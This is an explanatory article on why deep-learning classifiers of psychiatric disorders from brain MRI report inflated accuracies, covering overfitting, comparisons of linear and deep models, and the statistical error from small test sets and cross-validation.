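# Small brain-imaging datasets, deep-learning diagnosis in psychiatry, and the limits of transfer learning

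## Brain scans, psychiatric diagnosis and what an accuracy figure means

For about two decades, psychiatry researchers have tried to train computer models to diagnose mental disorders from brain scans. The model takes a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan and returns a label, such as depression or no depression. Early attempts used fairly simple statistical methods. Over the past decade, many researchers have turned to deep neural networks, which pass the data through a long series of adjustable calculations and have done very well at recognising objects in photographs. The published accuracies that look high enough for clinical use come mostly from studies of small groups of people, and larger studies of the same diagnoses have found much lower accuracies.

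*Promises and pitfalls of deep neural networks in neuroimaging-based psychiatric research* (Eitel, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) cites a number of studies that identified depression from scans of brain anatomy with accuracies above 90%. It contrasts them with a 2018 competition in which 49 teams worked with data from 2,240 people, and no team exceeded 65% on the people held back for testing. The same pattern appears in autism research. In the tables of *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* (Quaak, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2021), a study of 42 people has an accuracy of 92.8%, while most studies of a shared collection of about a thousand people fall between 65% and 71%. *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* (Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2025) tried a deep network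 on data from 7,012 people at 31 sites. The network scored 51% at sites it had not seen in training, where random guessing would score 50%.

This is odd, because more data usually makes a model better. Understanding what could have gone wrong requires knowing what data the models use and how researchers calculate their accuracy.

### Diagnosis without a laboratory test

A psychiatrist diagnoses mainly by talking to the patient and comparing the answers with written criteria. The best-known criteria are in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which lists nearly 300 conditions, according to Scientific American's *Psychiatrists plan to overhaul the mental health bible*. Hospitals scan some psychiatric patients, chiefly to rule out another cause, such as a tumour. A biomarker is a bodily characteristic that a laboratory or scanner can measure objectively, such as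 long-term blood sugar levels in diabetes. In Nautilus' *I’m Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026), a member of the DSM's strategic committee stated that the only scientifically valid biomarkers for any psychiatric condition are the proteins that help to diagnose Alzheimer's disease.

Psychiatrists have good reasons to want a diagnostic test. Depression can be hard to recognise, especially early on, and *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* attributes part of the risk of misdiagnosis to the subjectivity of self-reported symptoms. Treatment also involves a good deal of trial and error. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues cite response and remission rates as low as 36.8% after a first treatment for depression. In January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* proposed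 making biological factors one of four parts of a future assessment, with brain imaging among the candidates.

Human readers cannot reliably identify a psychiatric disorder by looking at a brain scan. In one schizophrenia study that Eitel and colleagues describe, five psychiatrists and two radiologists sorted 100 scans into patients and healthy controls (participants without the diagnosis), with an average accuracy of 62%. If the scans contain diagnostic information that these readers missed, it will probably take a machine to find it.

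### What the model receives

Structural MRI shows brain anatomy. The scan is a three-dimensional grid, often of more than a million cells called voxels, each holding a number for the brightness of the tissue there. Software can reduce the grid to a short list of measurements, such as the thickness of the cortex in each region or the volume of the hippocampus. Patients and controls differ slightly on these measurements on average. People with depression tend to have smaller hippocampi, and people with schizophrenia tend to have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. Because the two groups overlap, even a real average difference can provide little information about any one person.

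Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity, and produces a series of brain volumes over several minutes. Researchers usually condense this series by dividing the brain into regions, averaging the signal within each one, and computing how closely the signals from every pair of regions rise and fall together. The resulting table of correlations is the person's functional connectivity. With 116 regions there are 116 × 115 / 2 = 6,670 correlations, and with 200 regions there are 19,900. Even this condensed version contains far more numbers per person than most studies have participants.

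### Training a classifier

A classifier is a formula that turns those numbers into a label. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, multiplies each measured feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds the results to a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*, and *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training starts with arbitrary weights. The computer calculates *p* for people whose diagnoses the researchers already know and measures the total error with a loss function. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. The model is linear, so a thinner cortex in a given region always shifts the sum in the same direction, whatever the rest of the brain looks like. The basic support vector machine, which is widely used in the field, is also linear. It looks for the flat boundary that leaves the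 widest gap between the two groups.

A 3D convolutional network starts from the voxels instead. Its first layer has small filters, say 3 × 3 × 3 voxels with 27 weights each. The network slides each filter across the whole scan and computes a weighted sum at every position, which produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. It then applies a nonlinear function to the maps and usually shrinks them, and the next layer applies its own filters to the results. Early layers can pick up edges between grey and white matter, and later layers can pick up larger shapes. The last layer works much like logistic regression, except that its inputs are features the network has learned. Training adjusts all the filters and the final weights together.

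Eitel and colleagues summarize the hopes for deep learning on brain scans. A network might find patterns that nobody had thought to measure. Researchers might use transfer learning, training a network's early layers on a large collection of scans and reusing them in a small clinical study. Networks designed for brain scans might also need fewer examples than those designed for photographs. The review lists at least as many worries: small and mixed datasets, noisy scans, doubtful diagnostic labels, and networks that exploit differences between hospitals. It also notes that simpler methods had beaten deep networks in several neuroimaging competitions. *Deep learning for small and big data in psychiatry* (Koppe, Meyer-Lindenberg and Durstewitz, 2020) contrasts the millions of weights that a deep network may have with psychiatric samples, which were then still below 10,000 people.

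### Measuring the result

A model's score on the people whose scans it was trained on is almost no evidence of how it will perform on new people, because its weights were chosen to fit those scans. Researchers therefore divide the participants into three separate groups. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to compare versions of the model, such as networks with different numbers of layers. The version that scores best will have had some luck on the validation set, so researchers measure its final accuracy on a test set that they kept out of every earlier decision.

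With 100 participants, a three-way split leaves very few people in each part. Cross-validation makes better use of them. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers train on 80 people and test on the other 20, then rotate until everyone has been in the test group once. If they also need to choose between versions of the model, they should use nested cross-validation, which makes that choice by splitting each group of 80 again, without using the other 20. When the scans come from several hospitals, each fold can be an entire hospital (leave-one-site-out). This is a harder test, because the model is tested on scans from a hospital that wasn't in its training data. In all these schemes, the reported figure is an average over several models with different weights, none of which is the final model.

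Suppose, then, that a model has labelled 100 test people, of whom 20 are patients.

| | Model output: patient | Model output: control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Healthy controls | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Suppose a model labels brain scans from 20 patients and 80 controls, and gets 12 of the patients and 64 of the controls right. Its accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 76%. A model that labelled everyone a control would reach 80%. Sensitivity is the share of patients the model detects, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of controls it correctly clears, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 70% for this model and 50%, or chance, for one that labels everyone a control.

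Most classifiers produce a score, and the researcher picks the cut-off above which a person counts as a patient. A lower cut-off catches more patients but also mislabels more controls. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen control. The table gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.75 would mean that, ignoring ties, the patient scored higher in 1,200 of them. An AUC of 0.75 is therefore a different result from an accuracy of 75%, though the two are often presented in papers in ways that encourage comparison. Readers also cannot always work out the missing numbers, since only 29 of the 53 articles in the review by Quaak and colleagues reported both sensitivity and specificity.

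### Where the scans come from

Single-hospital studies are typically small. Most of the early studies that Eitel and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 100 participants, and most studies of depression had fewer than 200. The two deep-learning studies of depression that Quaak and colleagues found had 50 and 39 participants, including controls.

Pooling scans from many sites gives larger samples. The Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE) contains more than 2,000 scans of autistic and typically developing people from over 20 sites, and is so heavily used that it dominates the literature on autism. The equivalent for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is ADHD-200, from which studies have drawn between 349 and 1,167 people. The ENIGMA consortium combines data from research groups around the world. Its depression sample, on which the deep network scored 51%, had 2,772 patients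 and 4,240 controls. For bipolar disorder, *Using structural MRI to identify bipolar disorders* drew on 853 patients and 2,167 controls in 13 cohorts. Keck School of Medicine of USC's *Global team launches largest-ever study of brain function across eight mental illnesses* (2026) describes a much larger five-year project, begun in October 2026, to analyse over 94,000 scans from 27 countries with one shared method.

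Population cohorts now supply brain scans in large numbers. UK Biobank follows volunteers from the general public, and its imaging project reached its 100,000th participant in July 2025, according to *More than 1,300 peer-reviewed scientific papers have been published using imaging data*. Most people in such a cohort do not have the disorder being studied. Scans paired with a careful diagnosis remain scarce, because somebody has to find the patient, a trained clinician has to conduct the interview, and the patient has to agree to lie still in a scanner, perhaps while quite unwell. *Brain aging patterns among nine neurological disorders* (2026) assembled structural scans from 45,900 healthy controls and 2,698 patients, with the patients spread over ten diagnostic groups, an average of fewer than 300 per group. Transfer learning appeals to researchers because it could let them use the plentiful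 scans to help analyse the scarce ones.

### Four readings of one percentage

A headline such as "network diagnoses depression with 90% accuracy" can mean several things, and they need very different evidence.

At its weakest, an accuracy figure means only that the model fits the people in the study. A sufficiently flexible network can fit any labels, even random ones. No careful researcher would present a training score as a diagnostic result, but a test score can come close to being a training score if data from the test participants influenced the model's development.

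A stronger reading of an accuracy figure is that the model works on new patients and controls whom the same team recruits in the same way and scans on the same machine. Cross-validation within one hospital can support this reading if no test data leaks into training and the group is large enough for the figure to be stable. Most published figures support this reading at best.

Only data from other hospitals can show whether the model also works there. In external validation, researchers test a finished model on people from hospitals that played no part in building it. One schizophrenia network in the review by Eitel and colleagues had an AUC of up to 0.90 on held-out data from the collections used to develop it, but 0.71 on an outside group whose patients were younger and had been ill for a shorter time. In the ENIGMA bipolar study, accuracy was 65.2% with all sites pooled and 58.7% when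 each test group came from a site excluded from training. Many studies never run an external validation. *Artificial intelligence support for diagnosis of neurodevelopmental disorders during childhood*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found that its absence was the most frequently named limitation.

Even a good result at a new hospital would not establish that the model helps a clinician, which is what matters to patients. This is because the usual study makes an artificial comparison between people who have a settled diagnosis and people who are well, and a psychiatrist seldom needs a scanner to tell those two groups apart. The hard cases are a first episode that could be depression or bipolar disorder, or a teenager whose symptoms do not yet amount to anything definite. Many of the brain differences found so far occur in several disorders, so a model could separate the ill from the well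 and still be no use for deciding which illness someone has. Errors also have different consequences in a clinic, where somebody would have to decide what to tell healthy people whom the model labelled as patients. In the table above, 16 of the 28 people labelled as patients were healthy.

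## Why a 3D network can memorise a small set of patients

A 3D convolutional network can fit every scan in a small study perfectly without learning anything about the illness. The usual explanation is that it has too many weights for too few patients. This explains why a high training score means little, but it is a poorer guide to how the network will perform on new people, because some models with thousands of weights per person do quite well on them.

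### Counting the weights

Take a layer in the middle of a network that receives 64 maps from the layer before and produces 64 new ones. To compute one new map, the layer needs a separate 3 × 3 × 3 filter for each incoming map, which comes to 27 × 64 = 1,728 weights, plus one constant. For all 64 new maps the total is

27 × 64 × 64 + 64 = 110,656.

The same layer in a network for photographs has flat 3 × 3 filters and 9 × 64 × 64 + 64 = 36,928 weights. The third dimension therefore roughly triples the number of weights in a layer.

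Some networks also have a dense layer near the end, which can add far more weights because it has a separate weight for every pairing of an input with an output. Suppose the network has shrunk each scan to 128 maps of 6 × 7 × 6 voxels. That leaves 32,256 numbers per person, so a dense layer with 512 outputs has 32,256 × 512 + 512 = 16,515,584 weights, about 150 times as many as the filter layer.

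Few psychiatric studies have even a thousand people to train those weights on. In *How and why does deep ensemble coupled with transfer learning increase performance*, Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise schizophrenia using 933 people, a large sample for this field. The dense layer above would have about 17,700 weights for each of them. Their own network, DenseNet121, is smaller. The 3D version tested in *Benchmarking CNN on 3D Anatomical Brain MRI* (Dufumier, Gori and colleagues, 2021) has 11.2 million weights, or about 12,000 for each of the 933 people.

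Designers can use even fewer weights by leaving out most of the dense layers. The network in *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks* (Peng, Gong and colleagues, 2020) does this and has 3.0 million weights, compared with 33.2 million and 46.2 million for two 3D versions of ResNet, a popular family of networks for photographs.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

In a simple example, two people each have a scan with only three voxels, which read 1, 0 and 2 for the first person and 0, 1 and 1 for the second. A linear model needs three weights, one per voxel, that give +1 for a patient and −1 for a control. The weights 1, −1 and 0 work if only the first person is a patient, −1, 1 and 0 if only the second is, 1, 1 and 0 if both are, and −1, −1 and 0 if neither is. Every possible labelling has a solution because there are two equations and three unknowns. The same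 is true for 100 people with 100 or more measurements each, unless one person's measurements are an exact linear combination of other people's, which noise in the scans makes very unlikely.

A deep network can often memorise its training set with its last layer alone. If that layer receives 512 numbers for each of 100 people, fitting their labels means solving 100 equations with more than 500 adjustable weights. This is usually possible for any list of labels, even if the earlier filters keep their random starting values. With 933 people, the last layer doesn't have enough weights, but the earlier layers have millions more that training can adjust.

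A researcher could therefore label each participant by coin toss, train a large enough network on those labels, and reach 100% training accuracy. On new people the accuracy would be 50%. The gap between the two figures is the usual measure of overfitting, and here it is due entirely to memorisation. With real diagnoses, the network learns some features of the illness and some chance patterns in the sample, and researchers can't tell from the training accuracy how much of each it has learned.

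A brain scan contains so many voxels that some may separate a small group of patients from controls by chance. Suppose each voxel had a random yes-or-no value, independent of all the others. With 10 patients and 10 controls, the chance that a given voxel separates the groups perfectly, in either direction, is 2 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in 524,000. A 121 × 145 × 121 grid, a common size for prepared scans, has 2,122,945 voxels, so about four would separate the groups by chance. With 20 people in each group, the expected number drops to about 0.000004. Real voxels resemble their neighbours, so this calculation is only a rough guide. A network can also combine thousands of voxels, which gives it far more ways to separate the groups than single voxels offer.

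Statisticians often split the error on new people into three parts. For a prediction of a number, such as a person's age, the expected squared error is

bias² + variance + noise.

Variance is how much a model's prediction for one person would change if the study were repeated many times, each time with a new sample of the same size. Bias is the difference between the average of those predictions and the best prediction anyone could make from that person's scan. A linear model has high bias if the true relationship is strongly curved. Noise is the part of the outcome that can't be predicted from the scan. Flexible models tend to have low bias and high variance, and adding people to the sample mainly reduces the variance. Classification errors don't divide as neatly into these three parts, but the same trade-off applies.

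Some of the variance comes from the random weights a network starts with, because different starting weights lead to different trained networks even with the same scans. Petiton and colleagues measured this by training 90 networks of the same design on the same 933 people, each from a different random start. On the same 133 test people, the AUC for schizophrenia averaged 0.725, with a standard deviation of 0.021. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of the 90 would be about 0.78 and the worst about 0.67. A team that trained several networks and published only the best score would overstate how well its method works.

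The trained networks had also reached substantially different solutions. When Petiton and colleagues blended the weights of two networks, moving in small steps from one to the other, the AUC fell along the way. Averaging the predictions of several networks narrows the spread, as does starting them all from the same pretrained weights.

### More weights than people

A high ratio of weights to people is not enough to ruin a model, since linear models trained on voxels also have one and do not fail. In their benchmark, Dufumier and colleagues trained a linear model and nine 3D networks on 500 people to distinguish people with schizophrenia from healthy controls, then tested all ten models on 394 people from a separate study. The linear model had about 400,000 weights, even though much of the 121 × 145 × 121 voxel grid lies outside the grey matter.

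They prepared the scans in two ways. Voxel-based morphometry warps each brain to fit a standard template and records how much grey matter there is at each point. The other, which they call quasi-raw, removes the skull, evens out the brightness and roughly aligns the brains.

| Model | Weights | Weights per training person | AUC, grey-matter maps | AUC, quasi-raw scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 400,000 | 800 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
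| tiny-VGG | 892,000 | 1,800 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| tiny-DenseNet | 1.8 million | 3,600 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| SFCN (design by Peng and colleagues) | 2.9 million | 5,800 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| DenseNet121 | 11.2 million | 22,400 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| ResNeXt | 25.8 million | 51,600 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 33.1 million | 66,200 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| ResNet50 | 46.1 million | 92,200 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| VGG11 | 50.1 million | 100,200 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
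| ResNet34 | 63.4 million | 126,800 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

On the grey-matter maps, a network with 92,200 weights per person did as well as one with 1,800, and the linear model's performance was nearly the same. The two largest networks did worst, so size may hurt performance somewhat, but ResNet50 is nearly as large and tied for the best result. How the scans were prepared mattered more than the number of weights. Every model did worse on the quasi-raw scans, where the linear model did no better than chance.

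Very large networks can predict well when trained on more people. Peng and colleagues trained a 46-million-weight ResNet on 12,949 people from UK Biobank, which is still about 3,600 weights per person. It predicted the age of people outside the training set with an average error of 2.32 years. The smaller network they designed, with about 230 weights per person, had an average error of 2.14 years.

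The weight count is misleading because training cannot set all the weights freely. Researchers use the term effective capacity for the range of patterns a model can realistically fit, given its design and training. For example, in a linear model whose weights all start at zero, each training step adds some multiple of each training person's scan to the weights. The 400,000 final weights are therefore a mixture of the 500 scans, and 500 numbers (one per person) determine all the weights.

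Regularisation lowers the effective capacity further. It covers anything a researcher adds to the training to discourage the model from fitting accidents, and the classic version is a penalty on large weights:

loss = error + *α* × (sum of the squared weights).

For linear regression with this penalty, the effective number of weights is exactly the sum of *d*²/(*d*² + *α*) over the independent patterns of variation in the training scans, where *d*² measures how strongly people differ along each pattern. With 500 people there are at most 500 such patterns. If *α* is 10, a pattern with a *d*² of 100 counts as 0.91 of a weight, and a pattern with a *d*² of 1 counts as 0.09. The penalty therefore shrinks the contribution of faint patterns much more than that of strong ones, which helps diagnosis if the illness shows up in a strong pattern and harms it otherwise.

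Convolution also restricts a network through weight sharing, because each filter reuses the same 27 weights across the whole scan. If a layer instead linked every voxel of one full-size map to every voxel of the next, with a separate weight for each link, it would need about 4.5 trillion weights. Weight sharing assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. This is clearly true of cats in photographs, but Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020), in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, doubt that weight sharing helps much with brains, because each region is always in the same place once software has aligned the scans.

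No comparably simple formula gives the effective capacity of a deep network, which can change even when the number of weights stays the same. When Peng and colleagues trained their network with a different standard algorithm for adjusting the weights, the test error rose from 2.14 to 2.39 years and the gap between training and validation error widened. Schulz and colleagues remark that some networks with far too many weights generalise unusually well, in apparent violation of statistical learning theory. The ratio of weights to people shows that a network could have memorised its training set, but only a test on other people can show whether it did and how much its predictions suffered.

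### Linear models and deep networks on the same scans

A deep network's flexibility is useful only if brain scans contain complicated patterns that a linear model misses, and if the dataset includes enough people for the network to learn them. Schulz and colleagues tested this on scans from 9,300 UK Biobank volunteers. The task was to place each person in one of ten groups defined by age and sex, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. They trained linear models, deep networks and kernel methods on samples of 100 to 8,000 people, and for comparison ran the same kinds of model on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Kernel methods draw curved boundaries of a kind the researcher picks in advance.

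On the digits, the more flexible models were more accurate. With 8,000 training pictures, the convolutional network got 98.6% right and the best kernel method 95.6%, and the linear models did worse than either. On brain scans, the models performed about equally. Given single slices through the middle of the brain, logistic regression got 36% to 38% right and the convolutional network 35% to 37%. The linear models were also still improving with more data. On a list of regional brain measurements, logistic regression rose from 26.0% with 100 people to 31.8% with 1,000 and about 36.8% with 8,000. The team also tried the 3D network by Peng and colleagues on whole scans. It identified sex with 98.9% accuracy, against 98.0% for a linear model, and each explained 61% of the variation in age.

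One possible reason is that the scans hold few complicated patterns relevant to these questions. Another is that the scans are noisy. When Schulz and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to a condensed version of the digits, the advantage of kernel methods over linear models shrank until the results looked much like those from brain scans. So the scans could hold complicated patterns that models cannot learn from only 8,000 people. Schulz and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right.

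Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, replied that most of these tests had not let deep networks learn their own features from whole images, which is their main advantage. They gave two 3D networks complete grey-matter maps from 12,314 people in UK Biobank, using the same ten groups. After training on 10,000 people, the networks got 58.2% right, against 51.2% for the best standard method. The networks also did better at predicting sex (98.3% against 97.5%) and age (an average error of 2.94 years against 3.25). Abrol and colleagues also found a programming mistake behind the tie on age in the earlier study. The code had swapped the true and predicted ages when calculating the share of variation explained, and correcting this raised the network's figure. The mistake did not affect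 the result for sex.

The correction weakens the earlier study's case on whole 3D scans. The seven-point lead on the ten groups is harder to interpret because the networks and the standard methods received different inputs. The networks received maps that software had already segmented, warped and smoothed, rather than the raw images often mentioned in this debate. For the standard methods, Abrol and colleagues first condensed each person's two million voxels to 784 features, which may explain some of the lead. They consider the condensing a fair part of standard practice, and point out that the standard methods did about as well as the networks when given the features that a network had learned.

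On the ten-group task, the networks significantly outperformed every standard method only when trained on 2,000 people or more. With 50 or 100 people, Abrol and colleagues found no substantial difference, and they urged caution about samples of that size. This matters for psychiatry because most diagnostic studies are much closer to 100 people than to 2,000.

The benchmark by Dufumier and colleagues avoids the problem of unequal inputs by giving its linear model the voxel maps directly. For age and sex, they used 10,420 scans of 7,764 healthy people from 73 scanners, trained on 100 to 10,000 scans, and tested on people from another study. Up to about 1,000 scans, the linear model was competitive on the grey-matter maps. At 10,000, the large networks were ahead, but only by 0.7 years on age and 0.7 percentage points of AUC on sex. On quasi-raw scans, the networks did much better because the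 linear model could predict almost nothing from them. Networks can therefore replace much of the careful preparation, but they add little to prepared data until there are thousands of scans, so both sides are partly right.

More recent comparisons have not settled the matter in favour of deep learning. In *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis*, Han, Su and colleagues (2025) tested graph networks on functional connectivity data, including the ABIDE autism data. Graph networks treat brain regions as points in a network and repeatedly mix each region's data with that of connected regions. Logistic regression did about as well as the best of them on autism, where the top AUC among the existing models was 0.737. The mixing itself appeared to make predictions worse. As the researchers kept more connections, the regions' data became more alike and most of the graph networks predicted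 less well. Abrol and colleagues' objection also applies here, since the networks started from a table of correlations rather than from the scans.

In *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models*, Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues (September 2026) compared a linear model on 178 anatomical measurements with convolutional networks and large pretrained networks. They found hardly any significant differences between the linear model and the best networks on Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and a tumour mutation. They could not train the convolutional network on the epilepsy training set, which had 82 people. None of these conditions is psychiatric, and most leave clearer traces in brain anatomy than depression does.

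Yu and colleagues suspected that the deep models lacked data, so they also trained all the models to predict age using data from 62,890 people. The best pretrained network had an average error of 2.54 years on new people from UK Biobank, and the linear model's error was one to two years larger. But the linear model clearly beat the convolutional network, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier benchmarks. The choice of convolutional network may explain this, because Peng and colleagues had reached an error of 2.14 years on UK Biobank with about a fifth as many people.

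On carefully prepared scans, deep networks in these studies did clearly better only at predicting age and sex, with thousands of scans. Age and sex are also much easier to read from a scan than a psychiatric diagnosis, and their labels are almost never wrong. With only 428 people in the training set, Abrol and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage in predicting scores on a short test of mental abilities, but it was small (an average error of 1.74 points against 1.81). The advantage on schizophrenia with quasi-raw scans and 500 people was much larger, with an AUC of 0.72 for DenseNet121 against 0.51 for the linear model, but the linear model reached 0.78 when given grey-matter maps. The big benchmarks therefore give little reason to expect a 3D network to have a large advantage over logistic regression in a study of 150 patients with well-prepared scans.

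### Measures against overfitting

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the scans, such as copies shifted by a voxel or two or flipped left to right, so that the network cannot rely on exact positions. Dropout, often used alongside it, switches off a random share of a layer's inputs at each training step. When Peng and colleagues trained on 2,072 people, shifting, mirroring and dropout each cut the error in predicted age by 0.1 to 0.5 years, and all three together cut it by 0.85 years, to 2.82 years. With 12,949 people, all three together cut the error by 0.46 years, a smaller gain, as one would expect if the techniques partly make up for missing data.

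Dufumier and colleagues found much less benefit from augmentation when they used 500 people. It made age predictions worse overall. For schizophrenia, cropping, blurring and small geometric changes helped somewhat on the grey-matter maps, but simulated scanner faults did not. They tested each alteration separately and on people from other hospitals, which may explain part of the disagreement. Augmentation is also limited because altered copies of a scan add no new patients.

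Choosing a smaller network is easy and seldom hurts performance when data are scarce. In the table above, the two tiny networks do as well as any of the larger ones on grey-matter maps. Larger networks can do better when minimally prepared data are plentiful. With 10,000 quasi-raw scans, DenseNet121's error in predicting age was 1.7 years lower than its tiny version's. At sample sizes in between, adding layers can substantially increase test error. When Peng and colleagues added one dense layer to their network, trained on 2,072 people, the training error hardly changed, but the test error rose to 3.59 years. Rahman (2026), in *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, also found that the lightest of four networks generalised best in a study of early Parkinson's disease. That study had 40 participants and only four people in each test set, and Rahman treats its figures as indicative at most.

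In early stopping, the researcher halts training when the error on the validation set stops falling, before the network has had time to memorise the remaining training cases. Abrol and colleagues stopped after 20 passes through the data without improvement. Most teams now use some form of early stopping by default, so its separate effect is hard to isolate in these benchmarks. The stopping point does matter for networks that start from random weights. Petiton and colleagues found that such a network's weights at its best pass and at its last pass were separate solutions, with a drop in AUC between them. Early stopping also needs a validation set large enough to show when the error has really stopped falling, and in a study of 60 people that set may contain fewer than ten.

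## How small test sets produce high accuracies by chance

A small test set makes a model's measured accuracy unreliable even when the model isn't overfitted, much as a poll of 20 voters is a poor guide to an election. A small test set alone can make a weak model look excellent, although models in small studies are usually overfitted as well.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a finished model has a true accuracy *p*, the share of people it would label correctly if researchers could test it on the whole population. Give each test person a 1 if the model is right about them and a 0 if it is wrong. The measured accuracy is the average of these ones and zeros. One person's result has a mean of *p* and a variance of

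*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

With *n* independent people, the variance of the total is *n* times as large. Dividing the total by *n* to get an average divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is the square root of that:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

About 95% of measured accuracies fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. If the true accuracy is 61%, the standard error with 20 people in the test set is 10.9 percentage points, so the 95% range is about plus or minus 21 points, or 40% to 82%. With 100 people it is plus or minus 10 points, and with 1,000 it is plus or minus 3. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

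Balanced accuracy varies more by chance when the groups are unequal in size. In the first section's example, the sensitivity of 60% is calculated from only 20 of the 100 people, so its range is plus or minus 21 points, and the balanced accuracy of 70% has a range of plus or minus 12 points. With 50 people in each group and 70% of each labelled correctly, the range for balanced accuracy would be plus or minus 9 points.

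Researchers can report this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in, for example, 95% of studies. The US Food and Drug Administration requires one when a company submits an AI-enabled medical device for approval, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026), but research papers often leave it out. André and colleagues tested the common ways of computing intervals on 24 medical-imaging tasks. The number of test cases needed for a trustworthy interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, and measures such as balanced accuracy needed more, so the interval from a small study may itself be wrong.

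### Drawing small studies from a large one

The formula assumes independent people and a fixed model. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) reports what happens with real scans, using 934 patients and 934 controls from the 2018 depression competition described earlier. A linear support vector machine trained and tested on grey-matter maps from these 1,868 people was 61% accurate.

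They then simulated many small studies. For every sample size from 4 to 150, they drew 1,000 random groups, each half patients and half controls. Within each group they ran leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold is a single person. Groups of 20 gave accuracies of up to 95%, and groups of 100 up to 81% (75% in the abstract). Some groups gave accuracies far below chance. All the groups came from the same pool of scans and went through the same analysis, so the differences were due to which people happened to be in each group.

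Flint and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the effect of training set size from that of test set size. In one, they trained models on groups of varying size and tested every model on 300 people. In the other, they trained a single model on 1,254 people and tested it on small groups drawn from 300 others.

| What varied | Number of people | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Standard deviation |
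|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole study | 20 | 10% | 95% | 15 points |
| Whole study | 100 | 35% | 81% | 6 points |
| Training set only | 20 | 32% | 69% | 7.1 points |
| Training set only | 100 | 51% | 70% | 3.0 points |
| Test set only | 20 | 35% | 95% | 10 points |
| Test set only | 100 | 51% | 79% | 4 points |

With 300 test people, none of the models trained on 20 or 100 people scored above 70%. With 20 test people, a single model scored anywhere from 35% to 95%. Flint and colleagues therefore conclude that a large test set, rather than a large dataset as such, protects against inflated figures. A team with 500 participants that trains on 480 and tests on 20 still has a margin of error of about 21 points either way.

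The single model scored 70% or more on 30% of the test groups of 20 people, close to the 28% expected with a true accuracy of 61%. It did so on 13% of the groups of 100, compared with an expected figure of about 4%. The 300 people from whom these groups were drawn may have been slightly easier to classify than average, also by chance.

To check whether the effect was peculiar to these scans, Flint and colleagues repeated the exercise with a dummy classifier that ignored the scans and guessed. The spread of accuracies again widened as the groups shrank. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin will get at least 14 of 20 diagnoses right about 6% of the time. The team also tried 48 other analysis pipelines (the full sequence of steps from prepared scan to label), some of them nonlinear, and found the same pattern.

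Flint and colleagues found that their linear model stopped improving once it was trained on about 30 people, and they suggest that researchers should not discard a model merely because its training set was small. This advice deserves more caution because the result comes from one simple model and a weak signal. They expect more complex models to improve with more training data, as the deep networks in the previous section did when predicting age.

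### Why cross-validation does not remove the error

Cross-validation tests every participant once, so a study of 100 people has 100 test results instead of perhaps 20. At best, the formula applies with *n* = 100. In practice the error is larger, because the results are not independent. In five-fold cross-validation with 100 people, any two of the five training sets share 60 of their 80 people. If the sample happens to include several patients with unusually large ventricles, most of the five models will learn to rely on ventricle size. The people they are tested on come from the same sample, so the models will tend to look more accurate than they would be on new people.

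Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured how large the error gets. He simulated two groups that a linear model could separate with 75% accuracy, ran cross-validation on samples of various sizes, and compared each result with the model's accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He also compared cross-validated accuracies on real brain-imaging data with accuracies on data he had set aside. The table gives his rule-of-thumb margins next to the margins the formula gives for a true accuracy of 75%. Both sets of margins cover the middle 90% of results, so they are somewhat narrower than the 95% ranges above.

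| Sample size | Margin from the formula | Varoquaux's margin for cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13 points | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±7 points | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±4 points | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±2 points | ±3 points |

Flint and colleagues found a similar spread in their experiment. Their leave-one-out results had standard deviations of 15 points with 20 people and 6 with 100, while the formula gives 11 and 5. Varoquaux warns that the margins can be even wider if the observations are correlated or the classifier is unstable. Both problems are common in this field, where the median sample size across the 642 studies he collected was 89.

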